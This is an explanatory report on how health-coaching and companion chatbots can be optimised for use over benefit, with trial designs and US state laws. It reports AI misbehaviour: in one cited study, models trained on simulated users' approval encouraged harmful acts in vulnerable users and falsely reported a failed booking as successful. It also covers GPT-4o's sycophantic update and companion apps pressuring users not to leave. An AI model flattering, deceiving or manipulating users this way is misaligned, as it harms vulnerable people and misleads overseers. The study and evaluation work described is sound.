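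The results on warmth and accuracy are probably the most directly relevant to coaching chatbots. Their main job is giving health advice, and one wrong answer can harm a user even if no attachment has built up over weeks. A coach with a narrow subject can limit the risk by using checked material and declining other questions, but users will still bring it mistaken ideas about food, pain and exercise.

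The companion studies offer little guidance on over-exercise and restrictive eating, because companion chatbots don't normally set weekly targets or congratulate people on meeting them. A health coach does both, so its narrower task could increase these risks.

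## Finding out what an assistant is optimised for

Researchers usually keep a chatbot's persona fixed throughout a trial, but a company that sells a coach can keep changing it. If the company tries several versions of a friendly character and keeps whichever people use most, the product may end up with a manner that nobody planned and no trial tested. A persona that was harmless in a trial can therefore become risky in a product, even if both began with the same instructions.

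### How use becomes the target

A company usually starts by measuring use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told them that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why use mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure.

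The next step is the A/B test, a randomised trial in which a company compares users given a new version with users of the old one. A/B tests are far more sensitive than most health trials. By the rule of thumb for the smallest detectable effect, a test with 100,000 people in each group can detect a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations, less than a fiftieth of the smallest difference FitTrack's trial could detect. A company can therefore detect tiny gains in chatbot use, while nobody can detect the effects on exercise or stress. Small gains also add up, since twenty changes that each raise chat time by 2% together raise it by almost half.

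User ratings can influence a chatbot more directly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. If a user's thumbs-up counts towards the score, the model learns to write replies that earn one. This kind of training can produce behaviour that no developer had in mind, whereas an A/B test can only choose among versions that developers have already made.

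Finally, managers can set explicit targets for usage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about an October 2025 memo that contained a goal of increasing ChatGPT's daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes another target, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which OpenAI missed.

All of these practices have legitimate uses. A thumbs-down, for example, often reveals a mistake. But a measure that is good enough for monitoring a product can mislead once a company optimises for it.

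Suppose version A of a coach gives the average user 10 useful minutes a day and 2 unwanted ones, meaning minutes the user would, on reflection, rather have spent on something else. Version B gives 9 useful minutes and 9 unwanted ones. A company that chooses by total minutes will pick B (18 against 12), although B is worse on both counts. Unwanted minutes can also increase more than useful ones, because the useful part of a conversation ends once the user has planned tomorrow's walk, while small talk can continue all evening.

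### A model of use without benefit

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that this can happen even if a company sincerely wants its users to be happy. They compare an online platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might refill the bowl, thinking the guest loves chips, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

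In their model, a user views a series of items, such as posts or videos. An impulsive side of the user, "system 1", reacts to each item. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next without deciding anything. Otherwise a reflective side, "system 2", decides whether to stay. System 2 also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and the model treats its preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine the result:

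- *v* is the average value of an item while the user is still getting something out of the session.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- *p* is the "moreishness" of the content, the probability that an item appeals to system 1.

For a user who opens the app, the averages are:

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

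net benefit = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The first part of each formula covers the time the user wants to spend, and the second covers the time after that, when only impulse keeps the session going. Raising either *p* or *q* makes sessions longer, but raising *p* reduces the benefit, while raising *q* increases it as long as *v* is greater than *W*. A company that sees only session length can't tell whether it has raised *p* or *q*.

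The two versions of the coach fit these formulas if each item takes a minute, *W* is 1 and *v* is 2. Version A, with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 2/3, has a net benefit of 10 − 2 = 8. Version B, with *q* = 8/9 and *p* = 0.9, has a net benefit of 9 − 9 = 0. Version B's users spend 50% more time with the coach than version A's users do, but they would be just as well off without it.

A company also ends up at zero if it can change only the moreishness and tries to make sessions as long as possible. Starting from version A, it would reach 10 useful and 10 unwanted minutes. Beyond that point, users would expect opening the app to leave them worse off, so they would stop using it. The company would see use rise steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

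A friendly persona might make a conversation both more valuable and harder to leave. Suppose a coach starts with 10 useful minutes and no unwanted ones, and that making it more charming raises *p* from 0 towards 1 and *v* from 2 towards 3 at the same rate. By the formulas, users benefit most when sessions last about 12 minutes, but the company can keep adding charm until sessions last nearly 30 minutes, when the benefit has fallen to zero. The same persona could therefore help users if it lengthens chats a little but leave them worse off if it lengthens them a lot.

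This is a theory about online content, without data on how real users behave. It is optimistic in assuming that people can judge accurately whether opening the app is worthwhile, so on average opening it never leaves them worse off. A lonely or anxious person may judge this less accurately.

The model also gives some support to companies that track how often people return instead of how long they stay. If people open the app deliberately, those who come back must expect some benefit. But they will return for a tiny benefit as well as a large one, and a well-timed notification can make opening the app impulsive too.

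### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when it is rewarded for winning users' approval. They started with a small version of Llama 3 that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on the results.

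In one setting, users told a therapist-like chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage them. In another setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

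The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users independent-minded and only a few gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before the training on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them to please them).

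Harm this rare is easy to miss in a small sample of conversations, just as it is in a small trial. Testers who write their own messages may miss it even more often, because they are unlikely to sound like the vulnerable users.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

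When the model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. Asking a chatbot whether it acts in the user's interests is therefore a poor way to find out.

The study had no real users, and the researchers chose situations in which approval and benefit conflict. It shows what a model can learn if some people reward harmful replies, but not how many people do. For a health-coaching chatbot, someone would need to measure how often users give a thumbs-up when told that skipping dinner is fine.

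### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users, though its model's behaviour was mostly less extreme. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. On the night of 27 April OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore an earlier version.

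OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. People in the A/B tests liked the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to users' reactions, which it later described as "the wrong call".

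Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that this version, called HH internally, had stood out in the A/B tests partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going. The version that replaced it had the problem too, since Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic.

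This is good evidence that people can return more often to a chatbot that its own maker considers worse for them, but it doesn't measure harm. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The complaints came from the most vocal users, while users in the A/B tests had liked the update, so the average user may have been happy with it.

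The flattery was also blatant. When somebody mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but people might take months to notice that a coaching chatbot had started to prolong each conversation slightly.

Users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o before this update. A Wall Street Journal report, quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, describes training on users' choices between two replies, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on this data did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but people liked the resulting model very much. A health coach that became more popular without improving anyone's health would follow the same pattern.

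Later events at OpenAI show how much a persona can matter to a company's growth. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o as its standard model with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate whatever users said, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to the four employees, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. In early 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders had told investors growth had recovered, thanks to updates that gave ChatGPT a warmer personality and made it better at office work. These reports don't show how much the warmer personality contributed.

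When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of users still chose the older model every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at 100,000 people.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, doing what the user wants clearly conflicts with prolonging the session. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded. The researchers held 200 short conversations with each app, ended each one with a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. Two of them then judged whether each reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

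| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Flourish is the wellbeing app with the chatbot Sunnie. The other five apps average 37.4%. The abstract gives this figure for all 1,200 farewells, but the average for all six apps is 31%. The abstract also calls them "real farewells", although GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation and the farewells came from a prepared list.

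The audit shows what the apps did but not why. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters, and on Character.ai users create the characters. A possessive reply could therefore come from the way someone wrote the character rather than from the company training for longer sessions, though the effect on a person trying to leave is much the same.

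The researchers also tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, then choose a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

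| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 70 |

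All five manipulative replies kept people chatting longer, but enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. The hint worked by making people curious. In a further experiment, it raised curiosity by about 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment unchanged. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so a health coach with short daily sessions could use it too. The researchers examined messages from people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, and three-quarters of those people said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

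The extra time was less than a minute and a half, in a single session that people were paid to take part in. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test whether the tactic still works after repeated use. A coach can also have a good reason to delay a goodbye. Asking "Before you go, what time is tomorrow's walk?" adds a few seconds of use and may get the user to take the walk.

### Reasons for companies to aim at results

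Companies also have reasons to help their users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) argues that people who get real help will subscribe for the long term. A company that charges a fixed monthly price for its coach earns nothing directly from an extra minute of chat, and it has to pay for the computing power each reply uses. Health insurers and clinics can refuse to pay for a coach that doesn't work, and a company with a reputation for manipulation may lose customers.

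These incentives probably restrain companies, but none rewards better health as such. People renew a subscription when they feel it is helping, and flattery can produce that feeling. A clinic rewards results if it pays for each patient whose blood sugar falls, but not if it pays for each active user.

Reputational pressure works best against crude tactics. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, messages in which the chatbot grabbed the user's arm or claimed to exist only for the user made people much keener to leave the app. Hinting that there was one more thing to say kept people longest. Because the hint didn't significantly increase their intention to leave or to criticise the app to others, a company that tracked both session lengths and complaints would keep using it.

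Some companies say publicly that they don't optimise for time spent. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

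These statements are useful because people can hold the company to them, but they leave room for other targets. In the August statement, OpenAI also says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. A company can pursue a 5% rise in daily users without aiming at time spent, and HH did well on daily return. The word "non-beneficial" leaves open who decides which time is beneficial. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the Model Spec, its published description of how they should behave.

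News reports suggest that the drive to increase use still strongly influences how assistants are built. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads Altman once called dystopian* cites a report that engagement metrics were taking precedence in the last stage of training, and that ChatGPT's follow-up suggestions were meant to bring people back daily. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* cites another report, in which Altman called for "better use of user signals". Both articles are second-hand accounts of a company's internal affairs, and "better use" could also mean using feedback more carefully.

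Advertising gives OpenAI another reason to want people to use ChatGPT more. OpenAI tells advertisers in *Ads in ChatGPT* that they can pay by the view or by the click, and longer conversations have more places for an ad. OpenAI says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and its more expensive subscriptions don't have ads.

Flourish is an encouraging example for wellbeing coaches because it put no emotional pressure on users in 200 goodbyes. It is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. We can't tell from one app whether its legal form, its purpose or simply its written instructions explain the lack of pressure.

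### What an outsider can ask for or observe

A clinic, journalist or user can learn a good deal about a coach's real target from the company's answers and from the coach's behaviour.

| What to ask or check | Suggests that use is the target | Suggests that users' own goals are the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which measures decided the last few A/B tests | Minutes, messages, daily return or ratings | Finished exercises and later practice |
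| Ask what the company does with user ratings | They are a reward in training, with little to counterbalance them | Staff use them to find and correct mistakes |
| Ask what targets the product team has | More daily users | More people who reach their goals, including those who then leave |
| Find out what customers pay for | Ad views or active users | Health results |
| Say goodbye many times | Guilt, teasing hints or new topics | A short farewell, or a reminder about the plan |
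| Tell the coach that the habit is now established | Reasons to keep chatting | Fewer messages and help with carrying on alone |
| See what the coach celebrates | Days of conversation | Days of exercise or meditation |
| Ask the same risky question as a confident user and as a dependent one | More indulgent advice for the dependent user | Equally sound advice for both |

A flat subscription fee fits in neither column, since people may renew because they are healthier or because they enjoy the company.

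The answers to the first three questions are hard to verify, so asking for documents is better, such as the results of a recent A/B test and the decision that followed. The answers can also be ambiguous. A company that says it collects user feedback may be using it to correct errors, to train the model to please people, or both.

Anyone with an account can carry out the last four checks, but each check needs enough repetitions. If a coach says goodbye without pressure 200 times out of 200, the true rate of pressure could still be as high as about 1.5%. The result applies only to the version tested, so the record should include the test date. OpenAI also publishes tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec.

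Bad behaviour in such checks is stronger evidence than good behaviour, because an outsider who never sounds like a vulnerable user may see only sensible coaching. Williams and colleagues point out that the most informative check uses the kinds of messages the model was trained on, which only the developer has.

Outsiders can also ask a company for an example of a version that raised use but that it refused to release. A company that chooses versions by their benefit to users should have several. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, so outsiders can reasonably ask how often it has done so.

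## Testing a persona before release and monitoring it afterwards

A company needs to measure more than popularity to identify a popular but harmful version of a coach and hold it back. Mindy's trial had 54 participants and didn't measure dependence, so it couldn't have supported such a decision. A better trial would test the effects of the character and the nudges separately and follow all participants, including those who stop using the coach.

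### Four versions of one coach

For the mindfulness programme, researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of a chatbot that use the same language model, facts about mindfulness and videos.

| | No nudges | Nudges |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Answers questions when the user opens the chat | The same, plus a daily message asking whether the user has done the exercise |
| **Friendly** | Gives the same answers as a joking dinosaur | The same, plus the same daily question in the dinosaur's voice |

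Suppose people finish 10% of their exercises with the plain coach and no nudges, 20% with the plain coach and nudges, 11% with the friendly coach and no nudges, and 21% with the friendly coach and nudges. Then:

effect of the persona = (11 + 21) ÷ 2 − (10 + 20) ÷ 2 = 1 percentage point

effect of nudges = (20 + 21) ÷ 2 − (10 + 11) ÷ 2 = 10 percentage points

A trial with only the first and last of these groups would show a gain of 11 points, and the researchers might well attribute all of it to the dinosaur.

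The friendly persona could also make nudges more effective. If the group with both finished 30% and the group with the friendly coach but no nudges finished 10%, the persona would have no effect by itself but would double the effect of a nudge. The persona's average effect, 5 points, would then match neither its effect with nudges nor its effect without them, so researchers should publish the results for all four groups.

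For a fair comparison, the plain coach should be polite and competent, because almost any persona will look good beside a rude chatbot. Both versions need the same memory, the same place in the email and replies of about the same length. Researchers also have to decide whether a picture of a dinosaur in the email is part of the persona. If they want to measure the effect of the conversation alone, the emails should look identical.

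These four groups can't show whether the chatbot is worth having at all. Adding a fifth group that gets only the emails and videos would test that.

### What to measure, and in whom

| Measure | How | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use | Minutes and messages per person, counting people who never open the chat as zero | Throughout |
| Programme use | Share of exercises finished, as one figure per person | Throughout |
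| Intention | The same question about a specific number of days, in every group | Before the programme and on its last day |
| Sustained practice | Days of meditation in one week, inside or outside the app | Three months and more than six months after the chatbot is gone |
| Outcome | Perceived Stress Scale | Before the programme, on its last day and at both follow-ups |
| Dependence | Distress without the coach, failed attempts to cut down, use that the person regrets | In the last week, then two weeks and three months after the chatbot is gone |
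| Other harms | Time with other people, postponed appointments, skipped meals, exercise despite injury | On the same days as dependence |

Everyone randomised should get every questionnaire, whether or not they still open the app. Sending the questions by text message or phone helps reach people who have deleted it. If researchers pay participants, they should pay them for answering the questionnaires and not for using the coach, because paying for use would inflate the usage figures.

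Dependence on a coaching chatbot is hard to measure at the start, because people cannot depend on a chatbot they have never used. With random assignment, the groups should be alike before the programme begins, so researchers can compare their later dependence scores without a baseline.

Withdrawing the chatbot from everybody on a fixed day shows whether people keep meditating without it and whether missing it causes them trouble. Some sadness on the last day is normal, so the questions asked two weeks and three months later matter more. By then, people who merely enjoyed the chatbot should have got over losing it, while those who depended on it may have looked for a replacement.

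One more question would help to separate enjoyment from waste: "Looking back, would you rather have spent some of that time on something else?"

### How many people the trial needs

The rule of thumb for sample sizes, 16 ÷ *d*², is a rounded version of this formula:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold (*p* < .05), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by convention, requires 392 people per group. On a stress scale with a standard deviation of 6 points, that effect is 1.2 points.

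In the four-version design, every participant helps to answer both questions. Researchers need 392 people with a friendly coach and 392 with a plain one, and half of each group can also get nudges, which makes four groups of 196, or 784 people in total. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 between the persona and the nudges, meaning that the persona's effect is 0.2 larger with nudges than without, takes four times as many people, or about 3,140.

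These sample sizes count only people who answer the final questionnaire. Kumar and colleagues cite estimates that 23–39% of people drop out of self-directed mindfulness programmes within ten weeks. If 39% of the trial's participants also stopped answering questions, it would have to start with nearly 1,300 people to end with 784. Recruiting extra people restores the trial's precision but doesn't remove the bias if different versions of the coach drive away different kinds of people.

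A trial also needs more people when some participants never use the chatbot. Suppose the persona lowers stress by 0.2 standard deviations among people who talk to it, but half of those with access never do. The average effect across the whole group is then 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting it takes 1,568 people per group.

With an even split of the 20 people in Mindy's stress analysis into two groups of ten, the formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 1.25 standard deviations, or 7.5 points on the same stress scale. A few weeks of videos and jokes were unlikely to have an effect that large.

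### Harms that affect few people

When researchers look for a harm in *n* people and find no cases, a simple rule gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Twenty-seven people had access to Mindy. If researchers had checked all 27 for dependence and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as about 11%. With 392 people and no cases, that upper limit falls to about 0.8%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 people with no cases.

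Finding a user who has been harmed doesn't necessarily mean the coach caused it, because some people skip meals or avoid their friends whatever app they use. Suppose 5% of people using the plain coach report restrictive eating, and the true figure for the friendly coach is 7%. A trial would need about 2,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Yet if a million people used the friendly coach, the same difference would mean 20,000 more people with restrictive eating.

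Few developers will run a trial of that size before release. But they can recruit some of the people most at risk, such as those with a past eating disorder or very little social contact, if clinicians supervise them closely. If a trial excludes these people for their own protection, developers can't learn from it what will happen when the same people download the app. Researchers can also agree in advance that a clinician will investigate every serious report, because a single detailed case may reveal a fault that doesn't show up in the averages.

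### A table for reading the result

Before the trial, researchers should decide on the smallest difference that would matter. The table below uses 0.2 standard deviations for both the outcome and dependence. After the trial, they look at the confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data.

- **Better or higher:** the whole interval is above zero and it reaches at least 0.2.
- **No meaningful gain or rise:** the interval stays below 0.2.
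- **Worse:** for the outcome, the whole interval is below zero.
- **Unclear:** anything else, including a result that nobody measured.

If there is no true difference, a trial with 392 people per group has an 80% chance of ruling out an effect of 0.2. "Use" in the table means either chatbot use or programme use, and researchers should fill in the table separately for each.

| Use | Outcome | Dependence: no meaningful rise | Dependence: higher | Dependence: unclear |
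|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Better | Benefit | Warning | Unresolved |
| Higher | No meaningful gain | Wasted time | Warning | Unresolved |
| Higher | Unclear | Unresolved | Warning | Unresolved |
| Not higher | Better | Benefit | Warning | Unresolved |
| Not higher | No meaningful gain | No effect | Warning | Unresolved |
| Not higher | Unclear | Unresolved | Warning | Unresolved |
| Either | Worse | Warning | Warning | Warning |

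Mindy's result belongs in the third row, last column. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots, which people found more engaging at first, come closer to the second row, middle column, if sadness at parting counts as a sign of dependence.

A warning is a reason to stop and investigate, and sometimes the right decision will then be to go ahead. A smoker who quits with a chatbot's help and then misses it is probably better off overall. "Wasted time" is also a harsh label for extra conversations that people say, looking back, they enjoyed. But a company that sells a health coach shouldn't present that enjoyment as a health benefit.

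The table is deliberately strict about missing information, so a company that never asks about dependence can't get a verdict of "benefit", however good its other results are.

### Keeping a comparison group after release

A trial of a few hundred people can't establish how a persona will affect a hundred thousand, and the product will keep changing after release. The simplest protection is to give a small random share of new users a version without the persona for several months. They get the same advice and exercises, so they lose little if the persona turns out to help.

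With 100,000 users, a 5% comparison group contains 5,000 people. If everyone answered a yearly questionnaire about stress, the company could detect a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. If one in five answered, it could detect a difference of about 0.09, although people who answer may not resemble those who don't. Paying a random 2,000 users to answer, and reminding those who forget, may be more informative than emailing a survey to everybody.

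The company's regular report on the product should then show stress, practice and dependence on the same page as the figures for use. It should also count people who finish and leave as successes if they have kept the habit. Suppose 1,000 people start with each of two versions of the coach, and after three months the company finds this:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Still using the app | 300 | 450 |
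| Of these, still meditating | 120 | 150 |
| Left the app but still meditating | 200 | 90 |
| Everyone still meditating | 320 | 240 |

Version B has 50% more active users, but version A has a third more people who meditate. A company that looked only at the first row would wrongly choose version B. To fill in the third row, it would have to ask people who have left.

A company that tests a new batch of users every week and treats *p* < .05 as an alarm has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the persona is harmless. After enough false alarms, staff will start to ignore alarms. It is better to set a stricter threshold for the weekly checks, repeat the test on new users after any alarm, and write down in advance which result would lead the company to withdraw the persona.

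Replacing the language model or rewriting its instructions can unintentionally change the coach's manner. Each such change should be tested against the comparison group again before it reaches all users.

### Tests of the model itself

Testing can reveal some problems before release. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark of 368 prompts covering 31 companionship behaviours in four categories. It classifies replies as reinforcing companionship, maintaining a boundary or doing neither. In tests of Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, companionship-reinforcing replies were much more common in all four, though the models differed markedly.

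Those models are now old, and their scores matter less to a developer than the method. The developer can give every prompt to both the plain and the friendly versions of the same coach. Since both versions use the same model, a difference in their replies comes from the persona. A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each version should answer every prompt several times.

The scoring needs the same care. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) notes that the original evaluation used one judge and one sample. The paper instead used three judges, who rated each reply as low, medium or high on ten behaviours, including agreement with the user, isolation and attempts to keep the user engaged. All three disagreed in only about 1.6% of cases. Agreement doesn't prove the judges were right, so people should still read a sample of the replies.

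A high score for reinforcing companionship isn't always bad. Kaffee and colleagues argue that emotional support and appropriate boundaries both matter for wellbeing, and a coach that answered every sad message with a reminder that it is software would be useless. Because the benchmark is about companionship, a developer has to add prompts that test the dangers specific to coaching, such as messages from a runner with a sore knee, a person who wants to skip dinner, or a user who says goodbye because the habit is now established.

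Good test scores don't guarantee good results with real people. ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) cites an Oxford study in which chatbots identified medical conditions in nearly 95% of clinical cases, while everyday users reached the right answer less than 35% of the time.

### Apple's study of a health chatbot

In November 2026 Apple began a study that could be far larger than any of these trials. Up to 200,000 American adults aged 21 or over can ask an app everyday health questions. The app draws on OpenEvidence, a medical AI service for clinicians, and links to the research behind each answer. AppleInsider's *Apple launches study into AI health advice* (2026) describes it as a year-long project.

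Apple says it will examine "everyday health actions", as well as how good the answers are, whether people understand them and what makes people trust them. It will also explore whether the app helps people prepare for doctors' appointments. According to ABC News, participants can rate the answers, will get occasional surveys, and can choose to share data such as their activity, sleep and resting heart rate.

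Health actions are a better sign of benefit than minutes of use, and the shared data could show whether people sleep or exercise more. But Apple's announcement doesn't mention a comparison group, a measure of dependence or a follow-up after people lose access. Apple may therefore find that people who trust the app walk more, but not learn whether the app is the reason.

Apple's app answers questions rather than acting as a coach with a persona, so it may carry less risk of attachment. The study's size would still make it very useful for finding rare harms. If Apple asked all 200,000 people about a particular harm and nobody reported it, the true rate would probably be below one in 66,000. Apple could also randomly assign some participants to a warmer version of the app at little extra cost.

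### California's rules on companion chatbots

No American law discussed here requires a company to show that a health coach improves anyone's health. The closest rules concern companion chatbots, and a friendly coach may count as one. California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some video game characters, but not health coaches. It could plausibly cover a coach like Beebo, which has a character and a memory. It is less clear whether it would cover Mindy, which forgot every conversation.

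The law requires operators to tell people that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. Operators must also have and publish a procedure for handling messages about suicide or self-harm. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

A three-hour reminder is poorly suited to how people use a health coach, because someone could depend on a ten-minute conversation every evening for years without ever seeing it.

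An earlier draft went further. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version, describes a duty to take reasonable steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Operators would also have had to undergo regular independent audits and report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide.

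By September, amendments had removed the bill's restrictions on engagement. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), an analysis of the amended bill, records that self-reporting had replaced the audits and that the bill no longer required operators to remind adults every three hours. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, withdrew its support because of the amendments.

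The rule on unpredictable rewards had a sensible aim. Kumar and colleagues discuss research on "checking habits", which form when an app keeps updating its feedback so that people look at it often. Such habits could encourage exercise, but could also become addictive. But the rule on encouraging engagement was much too broad for a health coach. It did not distinguish "Stay and chat with me" from "Have you done your ten minutes today?", so a strict reading might have banned the most useful thing Mindy did. A better rule would treat encouragement to use the chatbot separately from encouragement to use the programme.

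From July 2027, operators must tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count will be hard to interpret without the number of users. A rise could mean more distress, more users or better detection. The count also leaves out people who have come to rely on the chatbot but haven't mentioned suicide.

California has since added protections for children through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), known as Adam's Law, which became law on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, operators will also have to assess risks before releasing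 new products, which is the closest California comes to requiring a test before release.

Protections for minors may also affect a coaching chatbot meant for adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors.

Another California law, AB 489, directly limits the choice of persona. Developers may not state or imply that a licensed health professional is providing an AI system's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Calling a coach "Dr. Change", like the expert in Nißen and colleagues' experiment, would be risky in California.

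### Other states, China and federal regulators

Washington and Oregon have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that both restrict manipulative ways of keeping users engaged, which SB 243 doesn't. The fullest list is in Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the House's version of that state's bill. For minors, it covers:

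- prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use"
- feigned loneliness, guilt or distress when the user wants to leave or use the chatbot less
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to come back often

An outsider can test for these behaviours, and several match the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when they said goodbye to companion apps. A developer could also use the list to check personas for adults, although the law protects only minors from these techniques. The word "designed" may cause difficulty, because a company that selects a persona through A/B tests can end up with excessive praise that nobody designed.

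Washington also requires operators to look for signs of eating disorders in users of any age as part of their procedure for handling self-harm. After the failure of Tessa, this is an obvious precaution for a coach that talks about food. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that operators may find it hard to tell harmful messages from ordinary talk about health, and a weight-loss coach will face that difficulty every day.

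Oregon defines companions more narrowly, as systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal conversation. Many coaches will do only one or two of these. Oregon also exempts some software that supports patient care, so two similar coaches could be subject to different rules.

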